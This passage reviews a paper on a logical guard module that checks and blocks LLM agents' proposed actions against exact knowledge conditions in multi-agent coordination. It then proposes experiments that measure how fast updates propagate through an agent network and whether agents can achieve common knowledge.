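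In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) design a system in which the language model can only propose actions and doesn't decide what an agent knows. A separate logical module, the guard, checks each proposal against an exact record of who has learned what, and blocks the action if its conditions don't hold. For example, if A may call B only while A doesn't know B's secret, the guard allows A's first call to B and blocks a second.

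The guard requires knowledge in the strict sense, so an agent that is 99.9% sure doesn't qualify. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities the agent assigns to possible histories never changes the guard's decision, as long as none of them falls to zero.

They also prove that a program can always carry out the check for a limited set of conditions, such as "A knows that B has C's secret". The proof doesn't cover "A knows that B knows that C has D's secret" or common knowledge, so it wouldn't cover the condition the robots need before they stop. It also applies only to calls between two agents. Nasiri and colleagues have not yet reported tests of a working system.

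For a flooded update in a known network, a much simpler guard would be enough. Ordinary software could forward every update unchanged, much as the router does in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, and allow the joint action only when the clock reaches the update's timestamp plus its source's eccentricity. The language models could then not break the assumptions about forwarding. But a guard can only prevent an agent from acting too early. If all the agents must act, the software also has to start the action, because one of the models might fail to propose it.

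### How to test the diameter bound directly

A direct test needs an update that no agent could guess. For instance, an experimenter could give every agent the same six-digit code, then tell one agent that the code has changed and what the new one is. The experimenter would record:

- the round in which each agent first receives a message containing the new code;
- the round from which each agent gives the new code when asked;
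- every message in which an agent alters the code or fails to pass it on.

The first of these shows how fast the update travels, and the gap between the first and the second shows how long agents keep the old belief. The questions should go to a copy of each agent, so that asking them doesn't remind the original about the code.

Each agent should be the source in some runs. In the six-agent network, perfect forwarding takes three rounds from A and five from D, so a test that used only D as the source would miss delays of up to two rounds in updates from A. Running a plain flooding program on the same network would confirm that any extra delay comes from the models.

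Common knowledge is harder to test, because questions can cover only finitely many levels of what agents know about each other's knowledge. A better test would have the agents act, with a penalty if any acts alone. In one set of groups, every agent's instructions would contain the map, the forwarding rule and a statement that all the others have the same instructions. In another set, each agent would get the map and the rule privately, and in some runs one agent would get no map. Agents that understand the difference should act together at the earliest safe round in the first set and hold back in the second.
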